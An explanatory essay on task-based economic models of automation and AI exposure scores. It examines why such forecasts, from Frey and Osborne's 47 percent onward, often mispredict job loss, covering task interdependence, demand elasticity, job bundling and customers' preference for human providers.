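# Why task-based forecasts of automation can mispredict job loss: relationships, status and the value of a human provider

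## What is the task-based model, and how does it lead to forecasts of job loss?

The task-based model is an economic model in which production consists of many tasks, each done by a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper for the quality required. Economists developed it to explain how computers had changed wages and the mix of work, and it is now the usual starting point for forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect employment. Researchers list an occupation's tasks, judge which of them a machine could do or greatly speed up, and add up the result. Readers can easily take a high total as a warning that the occupation will shrink. Critics of that reading object that a task list omits reasons a job may stay intact: the tasks may depend on one another, someone may have to answer for the result, or the customer may want to deal with a person.

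The MIT labour economist Autor (2024) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's expertise in performing tasks. For example, drafting a contract is a task, and knowing contract law is a skill. An occupation, such as paralegal or truck driver, is a category of jobs that involve roughly the same tasks.

### Routine tasks

The modern task-based model began as an attempt to explain why firms that adopted computers also employed more graduates. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) proposed a "machine's-eye" view of work as a series of tasks. Computers at the time carried out stored instructions quickly and exactly, as the Jacquard loom of 1801 had done with punched cards. The economists therefore called a task routine if a machine could accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, as with record-keeping,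 calculation and repetitive assembly. A task was nonroutine if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them down, even if people did the work easily. Their examples of nonroutine tasks included medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing others and truck driving. Machines have since taken over some of the work in several of these.

In the formal model, output is Q = (R + C)^(1−b) × N^b, where R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is nonroutine labour and b is a number between 0 and 1. Because R and C are added together, a computer can replace a routine worker one for one, and the wage for routine work cannot stay above the price of computing. The nonroutine term multiplies the routine one, so cheaper routine input makes nonroutine workers more productive. As computing gets cheaper, some workers move from routine to nonroutine tasks. The model assumes that every worker supplies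 a fixed amount of labour throughout, so computerisation changes what people do and what they earn but puts nobody out of work.

American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted this quite well. Autor and colleagues ranked kinds of work by how much of each type of task they involved, on a scale from 0 to 100 fixed to the 1960 distribution. Between 1970 and 1998, the average for routine cognitive tasks fell by 8.7 points, while the average for nonroutine interactive tasks, such as managing and persuading, rose by 11.5. The industries that relied most on routine tasks in 1960 later adopted computers fastest.

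### Assigning tasks to people or machines

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later developed a more general version, which most current work uses, with no fixed division between routine and nonroutine tasks. It arranges all the tasks in an economy along a line, with those at which machines are relatively best on the left and those at which people are relatively best on the right. For each task, a firm compares the cost of using a machine with the cost of using a person. If a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes ten claims in that time, each claim costs $3. If software costs $8 an hour to run and processes four claims, each claim costs $2, so the firm uses the software even though it is slower. At some point along the line, labour becomes cheaper than capital. Capital does every task to the left of that threshold, and labour does every task to the right. *Occupational Tasks, Automation,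 and Economic Growth* (2025), a simulation study, takes this allocation by relative efficiency directly from Acemoglu and Restrepo.

Automation moves the threshold to the right, with two opposing effects on workers. Suppose there are 100 tasks, each absorbing 1 percent of spending, and people do 60 of them. Workers then receive 60 percent of income, called the labour share. If machines take over six more tasks, the labour share drops to 54 percent. This displacement effect would cut total pay by a tenth if output stayed the same. But firms automate to cut costs, and cheaper production raises output, including demand for the tasks that people still do. This is the productivity effect. If output rises by 5 percent, total pay still falls by about 5.5 percent, but if output rises by 15 percent, total pay rises by 3.5 percent. Output must rise by just over 11 percent to keep total pay from falling.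 Workers therefore do worse when a machine is barely cheaper than the people it replaces, because it displaces as many tasks as a much cheaper machine would but adds much less output.

A third effect counters displacement by creating new tasks in which people have the advantage, as software created the work of administering databases. If six such tasks replace six old ones that machines were doing, the labour share in the example returns to 60 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect. They attribute the slower growth of American employment over the preceding three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. In this framework, automation alone does not determine the net outcome for workers, so that outcome has to be established from evidence.

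*Tasks At Work* (2025), a more recent review of the framework, lists four things a new technology can do: make workers more productive at tasks they already do, make capital more productive, automate tasks by letting capital take them over from labour, or create new tasks. Only automation displaces workers directly, and forecasters mostly cannot tell in advance from their data which of the four effects a technology will have.

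### From a task list to an exposure score

Task-based forecasts use lists of the tasks in each occupation. The main source is O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes about a thousand occupations. A kindergarten teacher's entry, for example, includes involving parent volunteers in children's activities. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used O\*NET to produce what is still the most widely used measure of exposure to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or greatly speed up.

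Human raters and GPT-4 sorted the tasks into three groups. A task counted as directly exposed (E1) if a worker with a chatbot could finish it in half the time or less at the same quality. It counted as E2 if the chatbot alone would not achieve that but additional software built on top of it could. All other tasks counted as not exposed (E0). The central version of the score gives each E1 task 1, each E2 task 0.5 and each E0 task 0, then takes a weighted average across the occupation's tasks.

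A hypothetical occupation, the estate adviser, illustrates the arithmetic. An estate adviser helps families settle a dead relative's affairs. The job has five tasks, weighted here by the share of working time each takes.

| Task | Weight | Label | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft letters to banks and insurers | 0.35 | E1 | 1 | 0.350 |
| Search the firm's records and compile an inventory | 0.25 | E2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
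| Complete tax forms under current rules | 0.10 | E2 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| Meet the family and talk through their choices | 0.20 | E0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collect papers and valuables from the house | 0.10 | E0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Exposure score** | **1.00** | | | **0.525** |

The adviser's score is 0.525, so the occupation would join the group with at least half its tasks exposed. Small changes in method could remove it from that group. The score falls to 0.35 if only what a chatbot can do unaided counts, and rises to 0.70 with full credit for software that nobody has built yet. The score also depends on how tasks are weighted. Eloundou and colleagues had no data on the share of time each task takes, and instead gave tasks that O\*NET marks as core twice the weight of supplemental ones. If collecting papers is supplemental and the other four tasks are core, the score falls to 0.44.

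The national figures are sensitive in the same way. In widely quoted estimates, Eloundou and colleagues put about 80 percent of US workers in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent in occupations with at least half exposed. The 19 percent falls to 3 percent if additional software is left out and rises to as much as 49 percent if it is fully counted. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) took the GPT-4 ratings from 2023 and varied only the credit for E2 tasks. The number of American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 ranged from 5.5 million to 74.1 million. In the authors' view, no data can settle how much credit to give. Even with the credit fixed, the results depend heavily on who does the rating. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) cites a replication in which three newer AI models applied the 2023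 rubric and produced average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6.

### What it takes to read the score as job loss

The researchers who build these measures do not present them as forecasts of job loss. Eloundou and colleagues call exposure a proxy for potential economic impact that does not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them, and they do not predict adoption. Mouchel and colleagues write that exposure is not displacement. Autor has mocked the inference from exposure to job loss, asking whether "if you're exposed, you're hosed" in a talk covered in Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025).

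The slippage mostly happens later, when other people use the scores. Lund and colleagues traced the 2023 scores through later policy analyses and found that these often left out the original caveats. Alex Imas's essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* describes a cruder case. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted a weekend project that ranked occupations by an AI-generated estimate of how digital they were. It went viral as a picture of imminent job loss, although its website carried a warning against that reading.

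The estate adviser's score of 0.525 does not measure the time saved. If every exposed task takes exactly half as long, a chatbot alone saves 17.5 percent of the adviser's hours, and a chatbot with all the extra software saves 35 percent. (The rubric requires a saving of at least half, so the true figure could be higher.) If the saving is 35 percent and the software is cheap enough for the firm to buy, which the score does not cover either, a firm with 100 advisers could handle its present cases with 65. Forecasting that it will employ 65 requires four more assumptions.

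One assumption is that the tasks are separable, meaning that automating one leaves the work and value of the others unchanged. Suppose software drafts the letters to the banks. Someone still has to catch errors, such as a letter that names the wrong account, and may have more checking to do than before. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, distinguishes producing a first version from judging whether it is correct, and points out that exposure measures do not record which of the two the human does. Imas thinks the assumption of separability is almost certainly wrong for most real jobs. Eloundou and colleagues conceded that if occupations do not break down into tasks, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

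The forecast also treats the boundaries of the job as fixed. But the firm might give its advisers work that it used to send to an accountant, or split the role between someone who sees families and someone who supervises the software. Gans argues in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that if AI reads radiologists' images, a hospital can combine consultation with oversight of the AI in one broad role or hire a specialist for each. Nurski (2024), in *AI at work*, objects more generally that the task model leaves out the jobs, processes and organisations that lie between tasks and labour-market outcomes. This is a fair criticism of forecasts from a static task list, but it is less fair to the older research, because Autor, Levy and Murnane measured changes inside occupations, which accounted for almost half of the shift in demand towards graduates that their model explained.

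Sixty-five advisers are enough only if the number of cases stays the same. If the service becomes cheaper and 54 percent more families use it, the firm needs all 100 again. Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Imas gives the rule of thumb that productivity gains lead to more hiring where the elasticity is above 1 and to fewer workers where it is below. Demand for estate advice seems unlikely to grow much, because the number of deaths does not depend on the price of advice, though many families who now manage alone might start to pay for help. An exposure score does not measure how demand responds to price, so two occupations with identical task lists but different customers would get the same score.

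The remaining assumption is that the buyer does not care whether a person or a machine does the work. This means that the human premium, the extra amount a buyer will pay for a human provider over a machine whose output is otherwise equal, must be zero. The assumption is hard to see because part of it is built into the definition of exposure. The rubric requires equal quality, and a footnote explains that quality is equal when the recipient of the output "would not notice or care about" the AI's assistance. A rater who labels a task as exposed has therefore already guessed the customer's preferences, usually without having met such a customer. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that the raters, who were experienced in reviewing AI output, were not occupationally diverse.

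Under the rubric, tasks that need a high degree of human interaction, such as a demonstration in person, go into E0, so the adviser's family meeting scores nothing. This rule classes contact as something the technology cannot supply, but it does not measure whether the family would pay for it, or whether they would mind a machine writing the letters once they had met the adviser. Raters also tended to have difficulty with tasks such as counselling, where a norm or regulation calls for human judgement or empathy. Twenty years earlier, Autor, Levy and Murnane observed in a footnote that cash machines had taken over many of the bank teller's functions without being able to "make polite conversation while tallying change". They were right that a machine can replace a worker without copying everything the worker does, but some customers in some trades may still value what the machine leaves out.

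### Four outcomes that go by one name

A forecast can get all four assumptions right and still mislead if it doesn't specify what is being lost. The smallest change is that people do fewer of an occupation's tasks. For example, the estate adviser stops drafting letters, but nobody leaves their job. Exposure scores are most relevant to this outcome, but even here they show only that it is technically possible.

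Job loss, in the ordinary sense, is a fall in the number of people employed in an occupation, such as from 100 advisers to 65. Changes in pay can be a misleading guide to it. Autor's study of job descriptions from 1977 to 2018 found that proofreaders lost simple tasks and gained expert ones, so their numbers fell while their wages rose. Technology made taxi drivers' expert knowledge of the streets unnecessary, and their wages stagnated while their employment rose by 249 percent between 2000 and 2020, according to Stanford HAI.

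An occupation disappears only if no set of tasks remains that is worth paying a person to do under that title. Very high exposure does not show that this will happen. On the broadest version of the 2023 measure, GPT-4 rated 86 occupations as fully exposed, including accountants and auditors, journalists and legal secretaries. Full exposure means only that every task listed for the occupation might take half as long with the right software.

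A fall in the number of advisers need not lower total employment, because the 35 who leave may find other work. The 2003 model assumes that everyone does. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, total employment depends on whether higher output and new tasks make up for the displaced tasks across the whole economy, and on how wages respond. If wages are free to fall, lower demand for labour can mainly reduce pay, with most people still in work. Adding up occupational exposure scores cannot predict total employment, because the scores cover only the tasks that exist today and do not measure where else workers might go.

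## How accurate have task-based forecasts of job loss been?

The best-known forecast is that 47 percent of American jobs are at risk of automation. It comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne. Thirteen years later, only part of the forecast can be checked, because they estimated what machines could do and gave a loose date for it.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

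Frey and Osborne held a workshop with machine-learning researchers at Oxford's engineering department, where they labelled the 70 O\*NET occupations they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. For the other 632, they picked nine O\*NET measures of things they expected to be hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. They then fitted a statistical model of how the labels varied with those measures and used it to give all 702 occupations a probability of automation. Occupations above 0.7, which they counted as high risk, made up 47 percent of American employment, or about 65 million jobs.

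To check the model, they fitted it to half of the labelled occupations and predicted the labels of the other half, repeating this with a hundred different splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not, the model gave the automatable one the higher score about 90 percent of the time. That is a good result, but it measures agreement with the people at the workshop. If the workshop mislabelled an occupation, the model would tend to repeat the mistake. Accountants, the case critics cite most often, were among the 70 occupations labelled at the workshop, which judged them fully automatable. Occasionally the model disagreed with the workshop. For example, the workshop labelled waiters 0, meaning not automatable, and the model gave them 0.94.

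Frey and Osborne treated social intelligence as an engineering bottleneck, meaning a capability machines did not yet have. Their method did not measure whether customers would still want a person once machines had it. They put the probability of automation at 0.98 for both fashion models and sports referees, 0.95 for manicurists and 0.80 for barbers. In 2013 they could point out that chatbots failed to pass for human even in typed conversation, but that is no longer much of an obstacle. Customers' wish to deal with a person might outlast that kind of progress.

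They wrote that the high-risk jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They also said they had not tried to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, since that would depend on wages, regulation and public resistance. But elsewhere in the paper they described high-probability occupations as likely to be replaced "relatively soon", starting with most transport workers and the bulk of office support staff, so readers had some reason to take the paper as a forecast of job loss. If "a decade or two" is taken to mean two decades, the forecast period runs until 2033.

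### Why the OECD estimate was only 9 percent

Three years later, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn redid the estimate for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries* (2016), they put the share of American jobs at high risk at 9 percent. Their estimate was lower because they dropped the assumption that everybody in an occupation does the same tasks, not because they assumed weaker technology.

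Their data came from an international survey in which workers report what they do at work. They assigned Frey and Osborne's probabilities to the American respondents by occupation and estimated how these varied with each person's tasks, education and other characteristics. They used these estimates to predict a separate probability for each person's job. The share of jobs with a probability of 70 percent or above was 9 percent both in the United States and on average across 21 countries, ranging from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

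Bookkeeping clerks show why individual tasks made such a difference. Frey and Osborne gave them a 98 percent probability of automation, but only 24 percent of American bookkeeping clerks do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople, who scored 92 percent, only 4 percent do.

This is a good argument against treating an occupation as one uniform job. Still, the gap between 47 and 9 percent makes the disagreement look bigger than it is. Both figures count jobs with an estimated chance of automation above 70 percent, so a job whose estimate falls from 75 to 65 percent drops out of the count although its prospects have hardly changed. Regression predictions also tend to be closer to the average than the numbers they are fitted to, which by itself would push some jobs below the cut-off. The 9 percent figure also starts from Frey and Osborne's scores, which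 Arntz and colleagues thought probably overstated what machines could do, so it isn't an independent check on the technology.

Neither figure predicts how many people will be employed, because a firm could keep the role of bookkeeping clerk and still halve the number of clerks it employs.

### Did the high-risk occupations shrink?

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) compares a later set of risk estimates with what then happened to jobs. Those estimates used the 2012 survey and put 14 percent of jobs at high risk. The comparison covers 38 occupations in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019.

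Total employment grew in every country. Occupations in the riskier half grew by an average of 6 percent, and those in the safer half by 18 percent. The risk scores therefore had some value as a ranking, but the typical high-risk occupation still grew. Six of the 38 occupations shrank, including handicraft and printing workers and a residual group of clerical staff. The scores were badly wrong for some occupations. Food preparation assistants, for example, had the highest risk, with half of their jobs in the high-risk group, but the second-fastest growth.

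Automation may not have caused the gap between 6 and 18 percent. In 2012, 74 percent of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, and over the next seven years their share of the working-age population fell by 4 percentage points. Some of these occupations may have grown slowly because fewer people were available to fill them. The recovery from the financial crisis, which was under way when the period began, also lifted employment almost everywhere.

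Employment did not grow more slowly in countries with a higher risk of automation. The OECD suggests that this is due to what Acemoglu and Restrepo call the productivity effect. Productivity did grow faster in the higher-risk countries, but a comparison of about twenty countries cannot establish the cause.

In *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*, Handel (2022) tested whether job losses had sped up in occupations thought to be at risk, as would be expected if recent AI and robotics were a break with earlier computing. He collected the occupations that prominent writers on automation had used as examples and compared their growth in 1999–2009 and 2008–18 with official projections to 2029. He found little sign of acceleration. A decline alone would be weak evidence of an effect from AI, because many of these occupations were already under pressure from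 older technologies such as e-commerce and office software. Handel's employment data end before generative AI arrived, so the test does not measure its effects.

### Accountants, bookkeeping clerks and customer service

Accountants and auditors are the standard example of a failed forecast. Frey and Osborne gave them a 94 percent probability of automation, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors* profile lists 1,579,800 jobs in 2024 and projects 5 percent growth by 2034. The Bureau's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* profile lists 1,532,400 jobs in 2025 and projects a 6 percent fall by 2035 because software lets fewer people do the same work. The economist Luis Garicano compares the two occupations in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. He argues that a firm can easily separate the clerk's tasks from the clerk, whereas an accountant also applies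 the law to a particular client and signs audits that banks rely on.

The two occupations had almost the same score, 94 and 98 percent, but the Bureau expects employment to grow in one and shrink in the other, which is evidence against using the score to predict employment. The projected decline in clerks doesn't support the score either, because a loss of 85,600 jobs over ten years is far smaller than it would be if machines took over the occupation.

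The projected growth in jobs for accountants has not happened yet, and it is weaker evidence against Frey and Osborne's forecast than their critics tend to assume. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will progress in line with historical experience, and warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress becomes much faster. Frey and Osborne's whole claim was that progress would be faster, and they noted in 2013 that the official projections assumed only normal technological change. Citing those projections against them therefore assumes the point in dispute. More than a decade after the forecast, however, there were still nearly 1.6 million jobs for accountants.

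Measured changes in employment are better evidence where they exist. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reports the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual employment figures up to May 2025, and several of the occupations it covers were scored for automation risk in 2013.

| Occupation | Probability of automation (2013) | Change in employment | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
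| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 98% | −6%, 2025–35 | Projected |
| Credit authorisers, checkers and clerks | 97% | −26.2%, 2022–25 | Measured |
| Secretaries, except medical, legal and executive | 96% | −1.8%, 2024–25 | Measured |
| Accountants and auditors | 94% | +5%, 2024–34 | Projected |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | −4.8%, 2024–25 | Measured |

Five occupations are too few to give a success rate, especially as the newspaper chose the three measured ones for their losses. Still, the last row suggests that forecasters can underestimate job loss as well as overestimate it. Frey and Osborne put customer service representatives in the medium-risk group, far below accountants, but the number of representatives fell by 130,180 in a single year. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that the Bureau projects a further loss of 141,800 of these jobs over the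 decade to 2035. That is only slightly more than the loss in that one recent year, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different data series.

### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a famous forecast about a single profession. In 2016 he told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten.

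Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training posts in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before. Radiologists' average income was about $520,000, up 48 percent since 2015, although inflation accounts for much of that rise. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said that he had meant the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

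His forecast was more accurate about what software could do than about what would happen to radiologists' jobs. Software can now match radiologists at detecting many specific conditions, at least in tests, but the predicted job loss did not happen, at least over ten years. Reading images is only part of a radiologist's work, demand for scans has kept growing, and hospitals need someone to take legal responsibility for the report. A preference for human contact probably has little to do with it, since most patients never meet the person who reads their scan. Radiology is therefore poor evidence for a human premium, though it is good evidence against inferring job loss from a single task.

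### Have AI-exposed occupations lost jobs?

More recent studies compare changes in employment among workers, firms or occupations with different exposure to AI. Their findings conflict less than their headlines suggest, mainly because they cover different people and different years.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) studied American firms from 2010 to 2023. They used the CVs of each firm's AI specialists to find out what the firm was using AI for, then measured how closely those uses matched the tasks in each occupation. This let them measure exposure to AI that each employer had actually adopted, which is a big improvement on a general score for what AI might do.

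Hampole and colleagues found that an occupation's employment depended on both its average exposure to AI across tasks and how far that exposure was concentrated in a few of them. Suppose two jobs each consist of five equally important tasks. AI can do a fifth of every task in the first job, and all of one task but none of the others in the second. Average exposure is 20 percent in both. The second worker can hand over one task and spend the time on the other four, where a person is still needed, but the first worker has no unexposed task to move to. The estimates fit this account. A one-standard-deviation rise in average exposure cut an occupation's share of employment within the firm by about 14.5 percent over five years, while the same rise in concentration increased it by about 7.5 percent.

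Firms that adopted AI also grew faster and hired more people overall. With all these effects combined, the worst-hit groups, in business, finance and engineering, lost only about 2 percent of their employment share over five years. Food preparation workers, who had little exposure to AI, lost share too, because their employers rarely adopted it and so grew more slowly.

Firms that adopted AI grew faster, but this may be because successful firms are more likely to buy it. Hampole and colleagues tried to address this by comparing firms according to the universities they had traditionally hired from. If those universities started producing more AI graduates, AI became cheaper for a firm to adopt, for reasons that had little to do with its prospects. This method works only if the universities affected the firm's growth in no other way. A larger limitation is that the data end in 2023 and mostly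 cover older machine learning. Hampole and colleagues expect the same forces to operate with generative AI, but their estimates cannot confirm it.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, at some 7,000 workplaces, about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers who had started using chatbots with those who had not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 percent.

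The main dispute is over how widely this finding applies. Users reported saving only about 3 percent of their working time, so a large effect on employment would have been surprising. The data end in 2024, before AI agents could complete long pieces of work without help. The comparison also centres on people who already have jobs, which makes it less suited to detecting jobs that employers never open to beginners.

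*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. The first version found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate work, and were largely absent where they use it for assistance.

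Critics mostly question the timing. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies were ending a hiring boom just as ChatGPT appeared, so young programmers would probably have had a bad few years even without AI. The pattern remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm and left out technology firms. These checks account for a general slump at an employer, but not entirely for firms that cut junior posts in particular for some other reason, such as having hired too many juniors in 2021. AI seems likely to explain some of the fall, but it is hard to say how much.

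The Danish and American results are compatible. If firms keep their staff but hire fewer graduates, the average worker will see almost no change, while people in their early twenties will see a large one.

In the year to May 2025, the Bureau's figures show that American employment fell by 0.2 percent across 18 occupations it had identified as likely to be affected by AI, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. The 18 occupations have about 10 million jobs between them. The fall was small largely because they include medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the healthcare sector. The other 17 lost 1.6 percent, for the second year running, according to the Daily Herald. These figures have no comparison group, and the Bureau chose the occupations because it already expected AI to affect them.

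In August 2026 the Bureau also began publishing its own exposure categories. TechInformed reports that customer service representatives and web developers are both in the "very high" group, but the Bureau projects that employment will fall 5 percent for the representatives and grow nearly 4 percent for the developers.

### Why employment figures cannot identify the cause

Suppose software appears that can do much of an estate adviser's work, and five years later the firm with 100 advisers still employs 100. The firm may never have bought the software, or may have bought it and found that it made too many mistakes with tax forms. The software may work well, and lower fees may have brought in enough new cases to keep all the advisers busy. Or the families may have refused to deal with a machine and paid extra for a person.

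The number of advisers is the same in all four cases, but their prospects are very different. If the firm has merely been slow, the jobs last until it buys the software. If the software is unreliable, they last until a better version comes out, which in the past few years has rarely taken long. If demand is growing, they last as long as it keeps pace with productivity. Once the software is cheap, reliable and widely used, only a preference for people could protect the jobs, and only if the families care enough to pay more for a human adviser.

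Separating these explanations requires other kinds of data. Purchase records would show whether the firm adopted the software, error rates would show whether it worked, and prices and case numbers would show whether demand had grown. Hampole and colleagues could separate some of the effects because they observed adoption and the growth of each firm. None of these employment studies can detect a human premium, because none observes what customers choose, and at what price, when a machine offers the same quality.

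An occupation's headcount can also stay stable while many of the people in it lose out. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, modelled what happens when language models automate the information-processing part of office jobs. In their simulation, people who were best at that part leave for other occupations and take large pay cuts. Those who are better at dealing with customers stay or move in, and average pay in the most exposed occupations rises. These are projections from a model that holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

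Shrinking occupations are just as ambiguous. Many callers may well prefer a human customer service representative, but the company usually chooses who answers. It will keep its staff only if cutting them would cost more in lost customers than it would save in wages.

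## Why can a job survive when most of its tasks are automated?

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that this could be good or bad for workers. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents might spend the day on strategy, and clients might buy more legal advice because it has become better and cheaper. Or there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers.

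A job can survive even if customers don't care whether a person does the work, though a preference for human lawyers would affect the outcome. A firm may still need people because of how the job's tasks depend on each other, and it may need more of them if lower prices bring in more customers.

### When tasks multiply

An exposure score adds up a job's tasks, but for many jobs it would be more realistic to multiply them, because one bad step can spoil the whole result. Imas gives the example of a cook who follows most, but not all, of the steps in a recipe. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a model of production on this idea and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Autor applied the model to automation in 2015. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes his argument that when machines make some steps of a process cheaper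 or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) turned this into a model of a single worker's job. The job has *n* tasks, and its output is the product of their qualities. The worker has *h* hours to divide among the tasks, and the quality of each task is the hours spent on it times the worker's productivity, *a*. Since the tasks are all alike, the worker does best by spending *h*/*n* hours on each. Output is then (*ah*/*n*)^*n*.

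The firm can rent a machine to do any task at a fixed quality, θ, for r per task. If the firm automates k of the n tasks, the worker divides the same h hours among the remaining n − k, and output becomes θ^k × (ah/(n−k))^(n−k).

Suppose a job has four tasks, and its output is the product of the quality of each. The worker originally does every task at a quality of 1, so output is 1. Machines then take over two of the tasks and do them at a quality of θ. The worker now has twice as long for each of the other two and does them at a quality of 2. Output becomes θ × θ × 2 × 2, or 4θ², which is higher than before if the machines are more than half as good as the worker was. If θ is 0.8, for example, output is 2.56. Gans and Goldfarb call the gain from concentrating on fewer tasks the focus mechanism. It can raise the worker's pay, because the two remaining tasks now limit a much larger output.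 Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices "will overstate displacement when tasks are complements".

The same arithmetic shows why a firm can go from automating no tasks to automating several at once. Suppose the machines do each task as well as the worker used to, so θ is 1. Automating one of the four tasks raises output from 1 to 2.37, a gain of 1.37. Automating a second raises it to 4, a further gain of 1.63. If each machine rents for the value of 1.45 units of output, automating one task loses money but automating two makes a small profit. As machines slowly became cheaper, a firm like this would change nothing for years and then automate two tasks together.

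The model's most doubtful assumption is that quality rises in proportion to time. An estate adviser with twice as long to talk to a family would probably do it better, but not twice as well. If doubling the time raises quality by only 41 percent, output in the four-task example is 2θ², and the machines have to reach a quality of 0.71 before the firm gains. If extra time adds nothing, the machines have to be better than the worker was. The focus mechanism should therefore matter most in work with a lot of room for improvement, such as a difficult negotiation, and hardly at all in tasks like collecting papers from a house.

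The focus mechanism would help explain why Hampole and colleagues found that employment held up better where exposure to AI was concentrated in a few tasks. But newer AI may leave people fewer other tasks to move to.

### Weak and strong bundles

Gans and Goldfarb assume that one worker does all the tasks that machines don't do. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, study what happens when the firm can split up the tasks. In their two-task model, AI can either help a person with one task, or do that task alone and leave the person with the other.

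A job's bundle of tasks is weak if splitting it costs little. AI then takes one task, and the human job narrows. If splitting it costs a lot, the bundle is strong. AI makes the person better at the job, but the person still supplies the whole service and keeps a larger share of what the customer pays. In Silicon Continent, Garicano describes three things that make a bundle strong.

One reason is unpredictable demand. Firms often don't know in advance which tasks a customer will need, which makes it hard to divide the tasks between people and machines. Yanhui Wu, Garicano's co-author, spent time with a leading customer service firm in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, which had been using a specialised AI model for two years. The firm still needed human agents to notice what customers were not saying outright and to avoid exchanges that could end up on social media. A call that seems routine can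 become delicate halfway through. A senior manager said that separating the delicate work from the routine work would require "frequent switches between the AI and human modes", and that coordinating them would cost too much.

This is one manager's view of one firm. The recent fall in American customer service employment suggests that the bundle may be weaker elsewhere, perhaps because many calls are as simple as they seem. *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, a trial at a customer service company, should provide better evidence. It is registered to run from March to October 2026 and is designed to test whether AI can handle the whole bundle of tasks and not just each task in isolation.

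Bundles are also strong when doing one task makes a person better at another, as when a radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan more accurately. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, models this kind of learning. In the model, when machines become able to do the first few tasks in a related group, output changes little or not at all, because workers still do some of those tasks by hand to stay good at the rest. Output changes more when machines can do the remaining tasks too, because workers no longer need the practice. Learning can therefore protect a task that a machine could already do, but the protection may end suddenly.

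The third reason tasks stay together in one job is that separate contributions are hard to measure. If AI drafts a report, a person edits it and the report turns out to be wrong, it may be hard to tell which of them caused the mistake. Giving one person the whole job reduces that difficulty and gives the client someone to hold responsible.

The cost of handing work over can also favour software. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps without a break. Suppose software can collect a dead person's bank records and write the inventory, but an adviser is slightly better at the step in between, matching the records to accounts. Using the adviser means handing the records over and then back. It may be cheaper to let the software do all three steps, even though it does one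 of them worse. The model fits existing patterns of automation, in which AI is more likely to carry out a step if it also carries out the steps next to it.

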